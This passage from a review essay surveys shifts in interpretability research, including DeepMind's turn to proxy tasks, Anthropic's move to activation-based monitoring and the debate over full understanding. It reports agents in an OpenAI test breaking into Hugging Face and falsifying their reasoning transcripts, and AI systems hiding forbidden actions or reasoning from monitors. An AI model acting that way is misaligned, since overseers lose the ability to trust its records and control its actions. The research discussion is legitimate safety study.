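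The team concedes that ambitious work might succeed with more time, and doesn't call it useless or say it should stop. Nanda himself seems more pessimistic. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin says that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

### Replies to DeepMind

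Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked on theories of intelligence, objected in the comments to the kind of reasoning behind the change. He doubts that people make important discoveries by choosing projects for their expected impact. He argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Ngo's examples show that open-ended research can succeed, but they don't show how often, because they leave out the many curious people who discovered nothing important.

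A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, makes a more specific objection. It argues that interpretability methods require more resources than methods that treat the model as a black box, but proxy tasks judge both by the same score. The research that survives will therefore be whatever beats the simple baseline, whether or not it produces understanding, and teams that intend to pursue both understanding and high scores will end up pursuing the scores.

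This is a risk for work whose benefits come late. The modular-addition study would have failed a test of immediate usefulness, since nobody needed a network to add modulo 113, but it gave the field its clearest example of a full explanation. Still, researchers who reject proxy tasks need some other way to find out when they are wrong. The reconstruction error that guided SAE research in 2024 was also a score, and it was less informative than performance on a proxy task.

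Dan Hendrycks, a longtime critic of mechanistic interpretability, thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable and blamed the field's deference to a few prominent people.

### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic kept the larger goal longer. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026), the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think at a higher level than individual components. Lindsey also co-authored the 2025 survey.

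Like DeepMind, he gives as one reason that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. But he puts more weight on new demands. One arises because developers may be losing an easier way to catch misbehaviour, which is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This often works, but only as long as the model writes down the important thinking. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

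Another reason is the number of incidents that need explaining. AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation prompted the behaviour. The team also wants to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour, because alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations.

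Henry describes an investigation in which nobody could look inside the model. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to falsify the transcripts, and about 7% of those examined by the evaluator METR contained small successful falsifications. METR could not query the main model involved, and its 91-page report doesn't mention activations or interpretability.

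The case supports Lindsey's argument that investigators need evidence besides written reasoning, but it doesn't show that written reasoning has become useless. OpenAI said that if its existing monitor of such reasoning had been running, it would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

In place of complete explanation, Anthropic mostly pursues "white-box" monitoring, which reads activations directly. The company already uses monitors on its products that are based on tools for translating activations into text, such as natural language autoencoders. Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. This change of direction makes the testing problem more urgent, because a monitor that wrongly reports a harmless thought could let a dangerous action through, whereas a wrong feature label in a research paper misleads a few readers.

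### The case for full understanding

Many researchers still work on reverse engineering. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an overview of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full-time. It names Olah, Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Stefan Heimersheim, Atticus Geiger, Aaron Mueller, David Bau, Yonatan Belinkov and Leo Gao, among others. They treat finding a network's mechanisms as worthwhile in itself, though not all of them expect a complete account of a large model.

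Cammarata makes the strongest argument that full understanding is feasible. He distinguishes two approaches. In the first, researchers examine the network's own neurons and circuits, using AI agents to run experiments at a scale that people couldn't manage. In the second, they assume that the network is tangled and train another model to untangle it. He thinks the field chose the second because it misread its early evidence, and that many of its disappointments come from that approach. He says his retrained InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, and that neurons in language models with trillions of weights look similar.

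If Cammarata is right, the poor results of SAEs are weak evidence about whether reverse engineering can work. He presents this as a working hypothesis, though. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. Potts and Hilton could be right about the present and Cammarata about the prospects, because it may be possible to understand a network's parts even if nobody has done so yet.

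The argument that full understanding is necessary is older. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that reverse engineering might reveal safety problems nobody had thought of, and help to anticipate those of future models. A proxy task can't reveal unforeseen problems, because somebody has to choose the task, and a monitor trained to notice known kinds of deception may miss a new kind. Tests of behaviour can't cover every possible input either. Only an account of the whole network could establish that it contains no mechanism for, say, deceiving its developers in some rare situation.

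Nanda calls this hope too narrow. It also sets a very high standard, because proving that a harmful mechanism is absent requires explaining almost all of a model's behaviour. An account that covers 99% of the behaviour still leaves room for a harmful mechanism in the remaining 1%, and rare mechanisms are the ones that dictionaries most often miss. Partial understanding may be useful for other purposes, but it gives little assurance that a model has no harmful mechanisms. The two sides disagree largely about whether the unexplained part will shrink enough in the time available, and neither has published anything that settles the question.

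### What the changes mean for multimodal models

Multimodal researchers may adapt to DeepMind's standard more easily than text researchers did, because they already have many practical failures to work on. The standard would also change what researchers try first. For example, someone who only wants LLaVA to stop reporting absent objects should try rephrasing the question as a choice before looking inside the model. Likewise, Damianos and colleagues' hallucination detector would have to beat simple probes to justify training transcoders.

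Lindsey's concern about unwritten reasoning applies more strongly to some multimodal systems than to chatbots. A robot controller that outputs only movements produces no written reasoning, so its activations are the main evidence of what it is about to do. A VLM can write down its reasoning, but may leave out what it took from the picture. Yet the tools that Anthropic is turning into monitors have mostly been tools for text.

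Less work on complete explanation would matter most for vision encoders, which studies of VLM circuits have left largely unexplained. A team planning 18 months ahead can often avoid the need to explain the encoder by intervening in the language model instead. Cammarata's hypothesis suggests that vision encoders might be readable neuron by neuron, since his clearest evidence comes from an image network. The low scores that Pach and colleagues gave CLIP's neurons don't rule this out, because of how their measure treats negative activations. Repeating Cammarata's neuron-by-neuron study on a modern encoder would show whether the encoder is as readable as his retrained classifier.
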